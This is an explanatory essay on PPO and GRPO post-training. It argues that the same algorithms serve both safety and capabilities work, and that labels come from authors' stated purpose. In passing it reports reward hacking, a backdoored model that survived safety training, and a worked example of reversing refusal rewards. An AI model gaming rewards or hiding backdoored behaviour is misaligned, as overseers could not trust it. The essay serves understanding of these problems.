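# When the same training methods are called safety work or capabilities work

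## Post-training, and what PPO and GRPO compute

Post-training is all the training a language model receives after it has learned to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Much of it is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model so that answers with high rewards become more likely. Two of the best-known algorithms are proximal policy optimization (PPO), which researchers at OpenAI published in 2017, and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2024. Some researchers present work with these algorithms as a contribution to AI safety, while others use them to make models more capable. Whether work is labeled safety or capabilities starts to matter when a company reports what it spends on safety, or when somebody proposes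 to limit the computing power that goes into more capable models.

The training of DeepSeek's reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, included both kinds of work. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes training the model with GRPO on 26,000 mathematics questions and 12,000 questions about harmlessness. A mathematics answer earned 1 if its final result matched the reference answer and 0 if it did not. The reward for the harmlessness questions came from another model, which the team had trained on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled "safe" or "unsafe". In the last 400 steps of training, GRPO ran on both kinds of question together. It is not obvious what in the training itself justifies calling the mathematics capabilities work and the harmlessness safety work, as most people would.

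### From predicting text to answering questions

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Pre-training sets these probabilities from a large collection of documents. For example, "Once upon a" very probably continues with "time", but the legal scholar Caputo (2026) points out in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that it could also continue with "midnight dreary".

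A model at this stage is not yet very good at answering questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, compares how two models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has only been pre-trained, names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organizations and an international convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which has been post-trained, names Bush, adds the dates of his two terms and stops.

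Lambert divides post-training into three methods. In instruction fine-tuning, developers show the model examples of requests with good responses, which mostly teaches it the format. In preference fine-tuning, they train it to give the responses that people prefer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the newest method, uses tasks where an automatic check can set the reward, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or code that has to pass its tests. The labels overlap a little even here, because Lambert describes preference fine-tuning as aligning the model to human preferences and adds that it also brings a smaller gain in capabilities.

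The main technique for preference fine-tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers start with a model that can already follow instructions. They collect human judgements about which of several responses is better, and use these to train a reward model, a separate model that predicts which responses people would prefer. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write responses that the reward model rates highly. The reward model replaces human raters at this stage because training produces more responses than people could read. In some projects, another AI supplies the preferences instead of people.

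Researchers call the language model being trained the "policy". The word comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is any rule that assigns probabilities to actions. For a language model, an action is writing the next token.

### Safety, alignment, capabilities and the tax

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Caputo defines it somewhat more broadly, to include the values of humanity as well as the requests of a particular user. Safety research is broader still and covers any work meant to reduce harm from AI systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an international list of research topics, includes several that can be studied without training a model to behave better, such as the assessment of loss-of-control risk, secure infrastructure for evaluations, and methods for verifying that a system works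 as specified.

Capabilities research is work that increases what AI systems can do. This definition refers to a result, while the definition of safety research refers to an intention, so one project can meet both.

The alignment tax is the performance or money that developers give up to make a model aligned. Some researchers use "safety tax" for much the same thing. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) divides the tax into two components, the complexity of implementing a safety technique and the loss of general capabilities, and argues that developers are more likely to adopt a technique when both are low. The tax is negative if alignment training improves performance.

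*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that safety training with ordinary GRPO lowered one reasoning model's mathematics and science scores and raised another's. The paper tested several models before and after training. In an 8-billion-parameter relative of DeepSeek-R1, the rate of harmful responses on the HarmBench test fell from 52% to 19%, but there was a tax. The model began to refuse about a quarter of the harmless prompts in another test, up from almost none, and its average on four mathematics and science tests dropped from 67.7% to 63.3%. In Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model of about the same size, harmful responses fell less, from 35% to 28%, while the average on the same four tests rose from 76.1% to 78.1%. Because both models were trained with GRPO, the choice of algorithm alone cannot explain why only one of them lost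 capability on these tests.

### One step of training

Before training DeepSeek-R1, Guo and colleagues trained a simpler model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, using only reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. Its training is a good example of what a single step involves.

The step starts with the policy sampling 16 answers to each of 32 questions, 512 answers in all. The answers to one question differ because the program picks each token at random, in proportion to its probability. A scoring procedure then gives every answer a reward.

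Next, the algorithm turns rewards into advantages, which measure how much better each answer did than expected. The raw reward would be a poor guide, because a score of 0.8 is disappointing on a question where the model usually gets 0.9 but excellent on one where it usually gets 0.1. Training should make an answer's tokens more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

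The algorithm then updates the policy by changing the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its probabilities) slightly in the direction that the advantages indicate. Usually, the training software also keeps a frozen copy of the model, called the reference model, and subtracts a penalty from the objective when the policy's probabilities move away from the copy's. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual reason for this penalty, which is to keep the policy from over-optimizing the reward model. A reward model only approximates what people want, so a policy that strays far from its starting point may produce answers that score well but that nobody would like.

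The process then repeats. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

### PPO's clipped objective

The simplest algorithms of this kind make one update from each batch of samples and throw the batch away. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted to get several updates out of the same batch. The difficulty is that after the first update the policy is no longer the one that produced the samples, and if training goes on pushing in the direction that the old samples suggest, the policy can change so much that it breaks. PPO removes the incentive to go too far. It maximizes this quantity:

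L(θ) = average over t of min( ρₜ Aₜ , clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aₜ )

θ stands for the policy's parameters, which training can change, and t for a position in the sampled text. Aₜ is the advantage of the token at that position. The ratio ρₜ is the probability the current policy gives that token, divided by the probability the old policy gave it when it generated the sample, so ρₜ equals 1 before the first update. The function "clip" returns ρₜ unchanged if it lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and otherwise returns the nearer limit. Schulman and colleagues suggest setting ε to 0.2. The function "min" takes the smaller of the two products.

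Suppose a token had a probability of 0.20 when the old policy sampled it, and its advantage is +1. As training raises the probability, ρₜ and the objective increase until the probability reaches 0.24 and the ratio 1.2. Beyond that, the clipped product stays at 1.2, so raising the probability further doesn't increase the objective. With an advantage of −1, training lowers the probability instead, and the objective stops increasing once the probability falls to 0.16.

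The "min" matters when a token with a negative advantage has nevertheless become more likely, perhaps as a side effect of changes elsewhere. Suppose the advantage is −1 and the token's probability has risen from 0.20 to 0.30. The ratio is 1.5, so the unclipped product is −1.5 and the clipped product is −1.2. The smaller is −1.5, so the full penalty remains and training still pushes the probability back down. Clipping therefore ignores a change only when counting it would make the objective higher.

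Schulman and colleagues tested how much clipping helps on seven simulated robotics tasks. They scaled the results so that a random policy scored 0 and the best run on each task scored 1. The average score was 0.82 with ε at 0.2, and slightly lower with ε at 0.1 or 0.3. With no clipping and no penalty, the average was −0.39, mainly because of a very low score on one task.

PPO estimates the advantages in this objective using a second network, the value function, which learns alongside the policy to predict how much reward is still to come from any given point. A standard formula, generalized advantage estimation, computes the advantages from these predictions and the rewards actually received.

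The 2017 work on PPO focused on control, and none of its experiments involved language. Besides the seven robotics tasks, the team trained a simulated humanoid to run toward a moving target and to get up off the ground while being hit by cubes. They also compared PPO with two established algorithms on 49 Atari games. PPO came first in 30 games by average score over the whole of training. By score at the end of training, it came first in only 19, while ACER, one of the two other algorithms, came first in 28.

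Researchers who later applied PPO to language models kept the clipped objective and included the penalty for drift in the reward. At each token they subtracted β log(p/q), where p is the policy's probability for the token, q is the reference model's, and β controls how strong the penalty is.

### GRPO's change

The value network adds substantial memory and computation because, as Shao and colleagues note, it is typically another model of about the same size as the policy. Its predictions are also difficult to make, since a reward usually arrives only at the end of an answer but must be predicted at every token. Guo and colleagues add that long chains of reasoning make this harder. A model may take back halfway through what it wrote at the beginning, so a partial answer reveals little about the final reward.

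GRPO does without the value network. For each question the policy writes a group of G answers, and the average reward of the group serves as the expectation. If r₁ to r_G are the rewards, the advantage of answer i is:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Every token of answer i receives this same advantage. The rest is close to PPO. GRPO takes the same clipped term with the same ratio and the same ε, and averages it over the tokens of each answer and then over the answers in the group. The penalty for drift moves out of the reward and into the objective, where GRPO subtracts β times the following quantity for each token:

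D = q/p − log(q/p) − 1

If the policy and the reference model give the token the same probability, q/p is 1 and D is 0. If the policy has doubled the probability, D is about 0.19, and if it has halved it, about 0.31, so changes in either direction are penalized. PPO instead puts the penalty inside the reward, where it adds up token by token. Guo and colleagues suspect that this discourages long answers, which is a drawback if the aim is to get a model to reason at length.

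Shao and colleagues designed GRPO for mathematics. They first applied it to a 7-billion-parameter model, using about 144,000 mathematics questions and sampling 64 answers to each. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder competition problems of the MATH benchmark. The rewards in that experiment came from a reward model, and the team noted that comparing answers within a group suits reward models because developers usually train them on comparisons too. A 2025 survey, *Reasoning Beyond Limits*, calls GRPO "an RLHF method" that refines mathematical reasoning, combining the vocabulary of human preferences with that of capabilities.

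The performance gap between PPO and GRPO may be small. When Guo and colleagues compared them on MATH, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with the default value of one setting in its advantage formula, but nearly as well once they tuned that setting. They favor GRPO largely because it needs less memory, computation and tuning.

### Four answers

Suppose a group of four answers has rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5. Each reward differs from the mean by 0.5, so the squared deviations average 0.25, and the standard deviation is the square root of that, 0.5. Dividing each reward's deviation from the mean by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. Software that divides by three instead of four when averaging the squared deviations gets a standard deviation of 0.58, which shrinks the advantages to 0.87 in size.

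The table gives two situations that could have produced these rewards. In one, the prompt is "What is 17 × 6?" and the reward is 1 for a correct answer. In the other, the prompt asks how to make a nerve agent and the reward is 1 for a refusal.

| Answer | Multiplication | Nerve agent | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 | refuses | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | 92 | complies | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 112 | complies | 0 | −1 |
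| 4 | 102 | refuses | 1 | +1 |

The two cases are identical from the reward column onward. The same advantages enter the same clipped objective, and training makes the tokens of answers 1 and 4 more probable and those of answers 2 and 3 less probable. The sampled text and the source of the rewards differ, but neither is part of the update rule.

Chen and colleagues, working on safety, define the advantage as the reward minus the group mean, divided by the sum of the group's standard deviation and a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. *AgentMath* (2025), which concerns mathematical problem solving with tools, uses the same definition, with a different letter for the constant.

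Suppose we reverse the rewards for the nerve-agent prompt, giving 1 for compliance and 0 for refusal. The advantages become −1, +1, +1 and −1, and GRPO will train the model to help with chemical weapons by the same procedure that trained it to refuse. Guo and colleagues write that the reward "decides the direction of RL optimization". The update rule does not specify the goal, so someone who knows only that a project used PPO or GRPO does not know what the project was training a model to do.

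### What the choice of algorithm still influences

The algorithm still matters because it affects how stable training is, how much training costs and how strongly the model is optimized for whatever reward is used. Developers constantly adjust the algorithm with these effects in mind.

The clipping parameter ε is one example. For the first stage of reinforcement learning in DeepSeek-R1, Guo and colleagues set ε to 10, fifty times the value Schulman and colleagues had suggested. A token with a positive advantage could then become eleven times as likely before clipping took effect. Guo and colleagues report that a low ε cut off the training signal for many tokens and hurt performance, while a high ε risked instability.

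Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, rewards of 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 also give advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1, although the answers hardly differ in quality. GRPO therefore updates the model just as strongly for a trivial difference in reward as for a large one, at least when the group splits the same way. A variant called Dr. GRPO, which *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists among several refinements, drops the division, so its advantages would be 0.5 in size for the original four answers and 0.05 for these.

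Guo and colleagues found that training for too many steps against a preference-based reward model could lead to reward hacking, in which the policy gets high rewards through shortcuts rather than better answers. In DeepSeek-R1's second stage of reinforcement learning, which had 1,700 steps, they used preference-based rewards only for the final 400.

Then there is the case where all the answers in a group earn the same reward. Whether they are all 1 or all 0, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the group teaches the policy nothing. Chen and colleagues work out how often this happens. If the policy gives a safe answer to some prompt with probability p, a group of G answers contains both safe and unsafe ones with probability

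1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

If a model refuses a harmful request one time in twenty, a group of eight answers contains both refusals and compliant answers only about 34% of the time. In their experiments, half of the eight-answer groups were entirely unsafe.

Many implementations of GRPO include a bonus for entropy, meaning variety in the policy's output, to encourage exploration. When the advantages vanish, only this bonus and the penalty for drifting from the reference model remain, and the result can be worse than no change. If the two have equal weight, and the policy has just two answers within reach, both harmful, which the reference model gives with probabilities of 80% and 20%, then by Chen and colleagues' formula the policy moves toward 67% and 33%. Its answers become more varied but no less harmful. Chen and colleagues observed this pattern in training on difficult harmful prompts.

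Training on mathematics has the same gap in its signal, but the gap is fairly easy to fix. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) trains only on groups with at least one right and one wrong answer. This excludes questions that are too hard for the model, but little is lost because there are plenty of others. In safety training, discarding the prompts on which the model always misbehaves would leave the behavior that most needs fixing uncorrected. Chen and colleagues instead give the model a safe reference answer to imitate. They also tried three methods that other researchers had developed against vanishing advantages in other settings. On Qwen3-8B, none beat ordinary GRPO on average safety error (16.1% to 16.5%, against 15.5%).

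That is the best evidence in this literature that safety training might need its own algorithms, though it comes from one comparison on one fairly small model. It also fits another explanation. The arithmetic is the same in both fields, but the rewards follow different patterns, and a remedy for one pattern may do little for another. GRPO would have the same problem with a mathematics question that no sampled answer solved as with a harmful request that no sampled answer refused.

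Training settings differ somewhat by habit, but anyone can choose any of them for any reward, so they do not reliably show the purpose of the training. *AgentMath* and *Reasoning Curriculum* omit the penalty for drift in their mathematics training so that the policy can explore more freely, whereas Chen and colleagues add one, on harmless prompts only, to keep the model from refusing ordinary requests. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate that model, names PPO and GRPO as the most prevalent methods for training on the outcome of an answer, and Chen and colleagues cite earlier safety work that uses each. The second stage of DeepSeek-R1's training used a single configuration for both the mathematics and the harmlessness questions.

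## How papers have labelled the same techniques since 2017

Readers can't tell from the algorithm or its settings what a project is training a model to do, so they mostly rely on the authors' description. A fairly small group of researchers, first at OpenAI and DeepMind and later at Anthropic, developed RLHF between 2017 and 2022. They presented it as a way to get AI systems to do what people want, and the same experiments produced much more useful systems. By 2024, when DeepSeek adapted PPO for mathematics, authors could describe very similar training almost entirely in terms of performance.

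### Learning from comparisons

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues set out to train agents on tasks for which nobody can write down a suitable reward, such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. A programmer could write a formula that roughly describes a clean table, but an agent might score well on the formula and leave the table dirty. In their introduction, they connect this problem to concerns about "misalignment between our values and the objectives of our RL systems". Their abstract gives only the practical motive, that people need to communicate complicated goals to a system before it can be useful.

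Their method replaces the formula with human judgment. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A reward model then learns to predict these choices. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that it assigns to the two clips, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability

1 / (1 + e^(R₂ − R₁))

When two clips have equal total predicted reward, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred, and a clip whose total is higher by 1 has a chance of about 73%. Reinforcement learning then trains the agent to earn the predicted reward. Christiano and colleagues wrote that any suitable algorithm would do for this step. They used A2C for Atari games and TRPO for simulated robots, both of which are older than PPO. Later work on language models uses the same formula to compare written answers instead of clips.

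"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) mostly reports ordinary performance. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to collect. The finding most relevant to misalignment came when the team gathered all the comparisons at the start of training. An agent playing Pong then sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept the ball in play almost endlessly.

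A year later "alignment" was in the title of a research agenda on such reward models, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018).

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to language models, using PPO. Their models summarized Reddit posts, and hired labelers chose the better of two summaries. Labelers preferred summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate the human-written summaries. Some of the benefit came from length, because the models trained on feedback wrote longer summaries. At 6.7 billion parameters, length explains about a third of the gap between the two kinds of training.

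The team gave a safety reason for working on summaries. A summarizer's made-up facts are easy to notice and do little damage, but the team expected more powerful systems to make subtler and more dangerous mistakes. They also called their techniques "generic", suitable for any task in which people can judge the output, and warned that somebody could use them to make a model more manipulative. One experiment gave some support to the worry about misalignment. As the team optimized harder against an early version of the reward model, labelers at first liked the summaries more and then less, until the reward model's scores ran opposite to the labelers' preferences.

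### InstructGPT's popularity and its tax

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the same approach to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, on a much broader range of tasks. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's outputs, mostly for prompts from OpenAI's customers. The team then used PPO to train the model against a reward model fitted to the rankings, and called the result InstructGPT.

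Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. They preferred a 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions.

The extra training took about 65 petaflop/s-days for the largest model, compared with 3,640 for pre-training GPT-3 (a petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day). Ouyang and colleagues concluded that investing in the alignment of existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones, at least for their customers' tasks. That comparison makes sense only if alignment and size are two ways of getting the same thing, in this case answers that people liked. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a blog post from around that time, mentioned "the obvious alignment angle" and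 added that people who cared only about capabilities should be interested too.

Much of InstructGPT's advantage seems to come from drawing out abilities that GPT-3 already had. The contractors judged how well an answer served the request, and the original GPT-3 often failed to treat a prompt as a request. When one prompt asked what a list in a short program was for, GPT-3 continued with four multiple-choice options, though on repeated attempts it answered the question about half the time. The contractors' judgements therefore do not show that the small model knew more or reasoned better than the large one. Still, an ability that appears only half the time is much less useful to a customer, so it is also reasonable to call the improvement a gain in capability.

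The safety results were mixed. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. On tasks such as summarization, where the answer should use only information from the prompt, it made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. The team had not trained it to refuse harmful requests, so it had become better at following those too.

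PPO training also caused an alignment tax, a drop in scores on two reading comprehension tests (SQuAD and DROP), on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, and on French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues reduced the losses by mixing in updates that made the original pre-training text more probable. InstructGPT then beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still trailed it on the other three. Strengthening the penalty for drifting from the reference model worked less well, because it reduced the reward considerably and never fully restored the scores on DROP and SQuAD.

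The researchers tried to recover the benchmark scores lost in alignment training because this loss, known as an alignment tax, gives developers a reason to use models that are more capable but less aligned. An experiment whose immediate aim was to raise benchmark scores could therefore count as alignment research.

The team distinguished its work from ordinary product development solely by purpose. In a footnote, they remark that companies commonly fine-tune models on human data, but to get good performance for a specific use rather than to advance the alignment of general-purpose systems.

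### A tax for small models, a bonus for large ones

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) looked more closely at the alignment tax in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They worked at Anthropic, and two of them, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, had helped write the 2017 paper while at OpenAI. Their crowdworkers supplied two sets of comparisons. For helpfulness, the workers asked the model for help with a task and chose the better answer. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke bad behavior, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and marked the more harmful answer. The team then used PPO to train assistants against a reward model fitted to both sets.

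The effect of RLHF on capabilities depended on the model's size. The models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and the team averaged each model's accuracy on seven language tests. The smaller models scored worse after RLHF, which the paper describes as "severe 'alignment taxes'". The 13-billion and 52-billion models had what it calls an alignment bonus. They did better than before RLHF when the prompt contained only the question, and equally well when it also contained worked examples. Because examples show a model what kind of answer to give, the bonus may have come largely from understanding the task without them. Bai and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why the same training raised the programming scores of models that had already learned to code. They presume that the models had become better at following instructions in general.

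Model size probably doesn't explain all of the difference. OpenAI's models scored worse on HellaSwag until the team changed the training, whereas Anthropic's two largest models improved on it. The scores of the two models of about 8 billion parameters that Chen and colleagues trained with GRPO in 2026 also moved in opposite directions. Bai and colleagues warn that alignment research on small models alone could mislead people about large ones. It seems just as risky to assume that a gain under one training recipe will appear under another.

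The effect of the harmlessness data alone on benchmark results is also unclear, because the tested models were trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data. The two aims did conflict. A reward model trained mainly on one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other. At an earlier stage of the project, many of the policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The authors attribute this to optimizing too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness.

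In *Constitutional AI*, a later Anthropic paper, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tried to reduce this conflict. They started with a helpful model that had not been trained to be harmless. They had it criticize and rewrite its own answers to harmful requests according to a short list of written principles, then trained a model on the rewritten answers. This model then wrote pairs of answers, and an AI judged which answer in each pair fitted a principle better. These judgments replaced the human ones about harmlessness, while people still judged helpfulness. The remaining steps followed RLHF. In crowdworkers' comparisons, the resulting assistants were less harmful at a given level of helpfulness than those trained on human feedback alone.

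The team wanted to learn how AI could help supervise other AI, to build an assistant that explains its refusals, and to make the principles behind its behavior visible. They also wanted to save time by letting developers change the training objective without collecting new human labels, which would be useful for any objective. The team found that more capable language models were much better at identifying harm, so the approach also benefits from progress in capabilities.

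### GRPO for mathematics and for safety

Shao and colleagues' paper introducing GRPO is structured much like the papers on RLHF, but its reward model was trained on automatic checks of correctness instead of people's preferences. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy on GSM8K and MATH. It also raised accuracy from 84.6% to 88.8% on CMATH, a Chinese test not used in the reinforcement learning.

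Shao and colleagues doubted that these were simply gains in capability. They sampled many answers to each question and scored them in two ways. Majority accuracy counts a question as solved if the most common answer is right, while pass accuracy counts it as solved if any answer is right. Reinforcement learning raised majority accuracy but left pass accuracy about the same.

Suppose a model answers a question eight times, giving the right answer three times and the same wrong answer four times. It fails by majority vote but succeeds on the pass measure, which requires only one right answer. If training raises the number of right answers to five, the model succeeds on both measures, although it could already produce the right answer before training.

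Shao and colleagues attributed the improvement from training to correct answers becoming more likely "rather than the enhancement of fundamental capabilities". They compared this with a "misalignment problem" that other researchers had found in the reasoning of fine-tuned models and reduced by training on preferences. They were therefore explaining a result about mathematics partly in the vocabulary of alignment. Bai and colleagues had already asked whether RLHF teaches a model new skills or concentrates it on behavior it already has, and thought the question might be ill-defined. Shao and colleagues' finding may not apply to all training of this kind, since they suspected that it arose because they used only questions from an earlier stage of training and a simple way of sampling answers.

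Researchers soon used GRPO for safety as well. Guo and colleagues used it for harmlessness in the last part of DeepSeek-R1's training, and Chen and colleagues used it to reduce harmful answers from reasoning models. The table compares these two papers with the earlier ones.

| Paper | Algorithm | Source of the reward | Stated purpose | Main measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | A2C and TRPO | Reward model fitted to human choices between clips | Teach goals that are hard to specify; address misalignment | Scores in games and simulated robotics |
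| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | PPO | Reward model fitted to human choices between summaries | Better summaries; long-term concern about misalignment | Human preferences between summaries |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | PPO | Reward model fitted to human rankings | Align models with users' intentions | Human preferences, truthfulness, toxicity, language benchmarks |
| Bai and colleagues, April 2022 | PPO | Reward model fitted to human choices on helpfulness and harmlessness | A helpful and harmless assistant | Human preferences, language and programming benchmarks |
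| *Constitutional AI*, December 2022 | Reinforcement learning modeled on RLHF | Reward model fitted to AI choices on harmlessness and human choices on helpfulness | Harmlessness without evasion; AI help with supervision | Human preferences on helpfulness and harmlessness |
| Shao and colleagues, 2024 | GRPO | Reward model fitted to checks of correctness | Better mathematical reasoning | Mathematics benchmarks |
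| Guo and colleagues, 2025 | GRPO | Correctness checks for mathematics; reward model fitted to "safe" and "unsafe" labels for harmlessness | Better reasoning, with harmlessness added late in training | Competition mathematics, among other tests |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | GRPO | Whether an answer to a harmful prompt is safe | Safer reasoning models | Harmful answers, needless refusals, mathematics and science benchmarks |

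The choice of algorithm correlates more with a paper's date than with its purpose. Researchers usually used PPO until 2022 and GRPO from 2024, whether they wanted better mathematics or fewer harmful answers. All eight teams also measured some form of usefulness or skill, including those mainly studying harm. A reader given only the algorithms and benchmark scores could easily take any of these papers for capabilities research.

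### From dangerous goals to following instructions

When Christiano and colleagues wrote about misalignment in 2017, they cited *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of machines far more intelligent than people. Three years later, Stiennon and colleagues used the word for a much milder problem, the gap between imitating human-written summaries and writing good ones. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues defined an assistant aligned with human values as one that is "helpful, honest, and harmless". Ouyang and colleagues later counted a model as misaligned if its answers were untruthful, toxic or "simply not helpful".

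By that standard, even a funny mistake counts as misalignment. Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 a French prompt asking for a story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded with more story ideas, while InstructGPT wrote the story about the frog.

The same word can cover both the frog example and a machine with dangerous goals because both involve a gap between what training rewards and what people want. GPT-3 learned to predict text from the internet, where a writing prompt may well appear in a list of writing prompts. Ouyang and colleagues adopted the 2018 agenda's aim of getting models to act according to the user's intention, so the word covers any failure to do this, however trivial.

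Ouyang and colleagues also presented InstructGPT as part of a research strategy. They argued that working on current models shows researchers what works, and that several proposals for aligning superhuman systems include RLHF as a component. They acknowledged that some problems may arise only with superhuman systems, and that their approach does not confront these directly. Whether instruction-following counts as progress on the original problem depends largely on how much of it carries over to such systems, which InstructGPT's results can't show.

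A definition based on the user's intention is also awkward when the user intends harm. InstructGPT was more toxic than GPT-3 when somebody asked it to be. Adding harmlessness to the definition deals with such users, but one name then covers two conflicting aims. Researchers are still working on the conflict, as the title of *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) indicates.

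Success in both respects still leaves the older concern open. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) cites a 2024 experiment on a model with a backdoor, a hidden tendency to behave badly only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. A combination of RLHF, fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers, and training on adversarial prompts failed to remove the backdoor. Such a model could look aligned in most conversations.

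### What subfields, team names and venues add

Safety and ethics researchers also use the word "alignment" differently. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analyzed 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. In their account, safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control, or how to make a system reliably pursue the right objective, while ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice, or whose interests the objective serves. The two groups seldom work together. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same category.

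InstructGPT illustrates why the ethics question matters even for ordinary instruction-following. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they aligned it to the preferences of their contractors, who agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. OpenAI's researchers wrote the contractors' instructions, and its customers supplied most of the prompts. A customer might want a model that keeps people on a website as long as possible, which those people may not want.

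Roytburg and Miller's study is less informative about the line between safety and capabilities, because it has no category for capabilities. They searched for papers using 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, filtered out irrelevant ones with a language model, and classified the rest by the keywords that matched. This method depends heavily on authors' vocabulary, so a paper that mainly improves a model's performance could be counted as safety work if its authors describe it in safety terms.

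*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) lists RLHF and Constitutional AI among the mechanisms of AI safety, but it restricts safety to unintended harm and classes defending a model against people who deliberately try to trick it as AI security. Training a model to refuse could therefore fall under either heading, depending on who is sending the requests. Caputo, writing for lawyers, treats the same two methods as tools for aligning models with human preferences, a category broad enough to include both answering a question well and refusing to give a recipe for anthrax.

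Team names give a little more information about purpose. Stiennon and colleagues attributed their summarization work to OpenAI's "Reflection team", and Ouyang and colleagues attributed InstructGPT to its "Alignment team". However, Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu, Ryan Lowe and Paul Christiano worked on both projects, and both used PPO with a reward model fitted to human comparisons. John Schulman, the first author of the PPO paper, also co-wrote the InstructGPT paper. The name "Alignment team" is decent evidence of what its members hoped to achieve, but weak evidence of how their training changed a model.

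Publication venues are even less useful for telling safety work from capabilities work. The papers by Christiano et al. and Ouyang et al. both appeared at NeurIPS, a general machine learning conference that accepts both kinds. Anthropic's two papers from 2022 circulated as preprints, and the 2026 paper on the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness still cites them as such. Roytburg and Miller exclude preprints, partly because they haven't been peer reviewed, so their data omits two of the best-known papers on harmlessness training. Three of the twelve conferences they cover specialize in ethics, fairness or trustworthy machine learning, but none of these four papers appeared at those three.

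### Post-training in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, RLHF was so common that using it revealed little about a developer's concern for safety. Dung and Mai define alignment research by its aim of preventing harm, yet they call RLHF "a default ingredient" in the training of many language models and note that it makes a pre-trained model easier to use. In the usual training sequence, they write, models learn most of their capabilities during pre-training, and the "alignment process" only draws these out and refines them. "Alignment" here is the name of a training stage, so every model that goes through the usual sequence has had an alignment process, whatever its developers wanted from it.

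The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* calls GRPO an RLHF method and lists it directly before direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on preference comparisons by treating them as a classification problem. The entry on GRPO is about mathematics and memory use, and the one on DPO about aligning models with human preferences.

Authors who work only on reasoning have less need to use alignment terms. *Reasoning Curriculum* attributes GRPO's popularity to its efficiency and to the success of DeepSeek-R1. The training it describes rewards only correct answers. It omits the common bonus for correct formatting, which the authors think can hinder exploration.

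Chen and colleagues put "safety alignment" in their title. The added word "safety" suggests that "alignment" alone no longer makes clear that a paper is about preventing harm. Lambert's textbook names methods after their training signal, such as preferences or verifiable rewards, which largely avoids the problem.

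## Classifying by where the reward comes from

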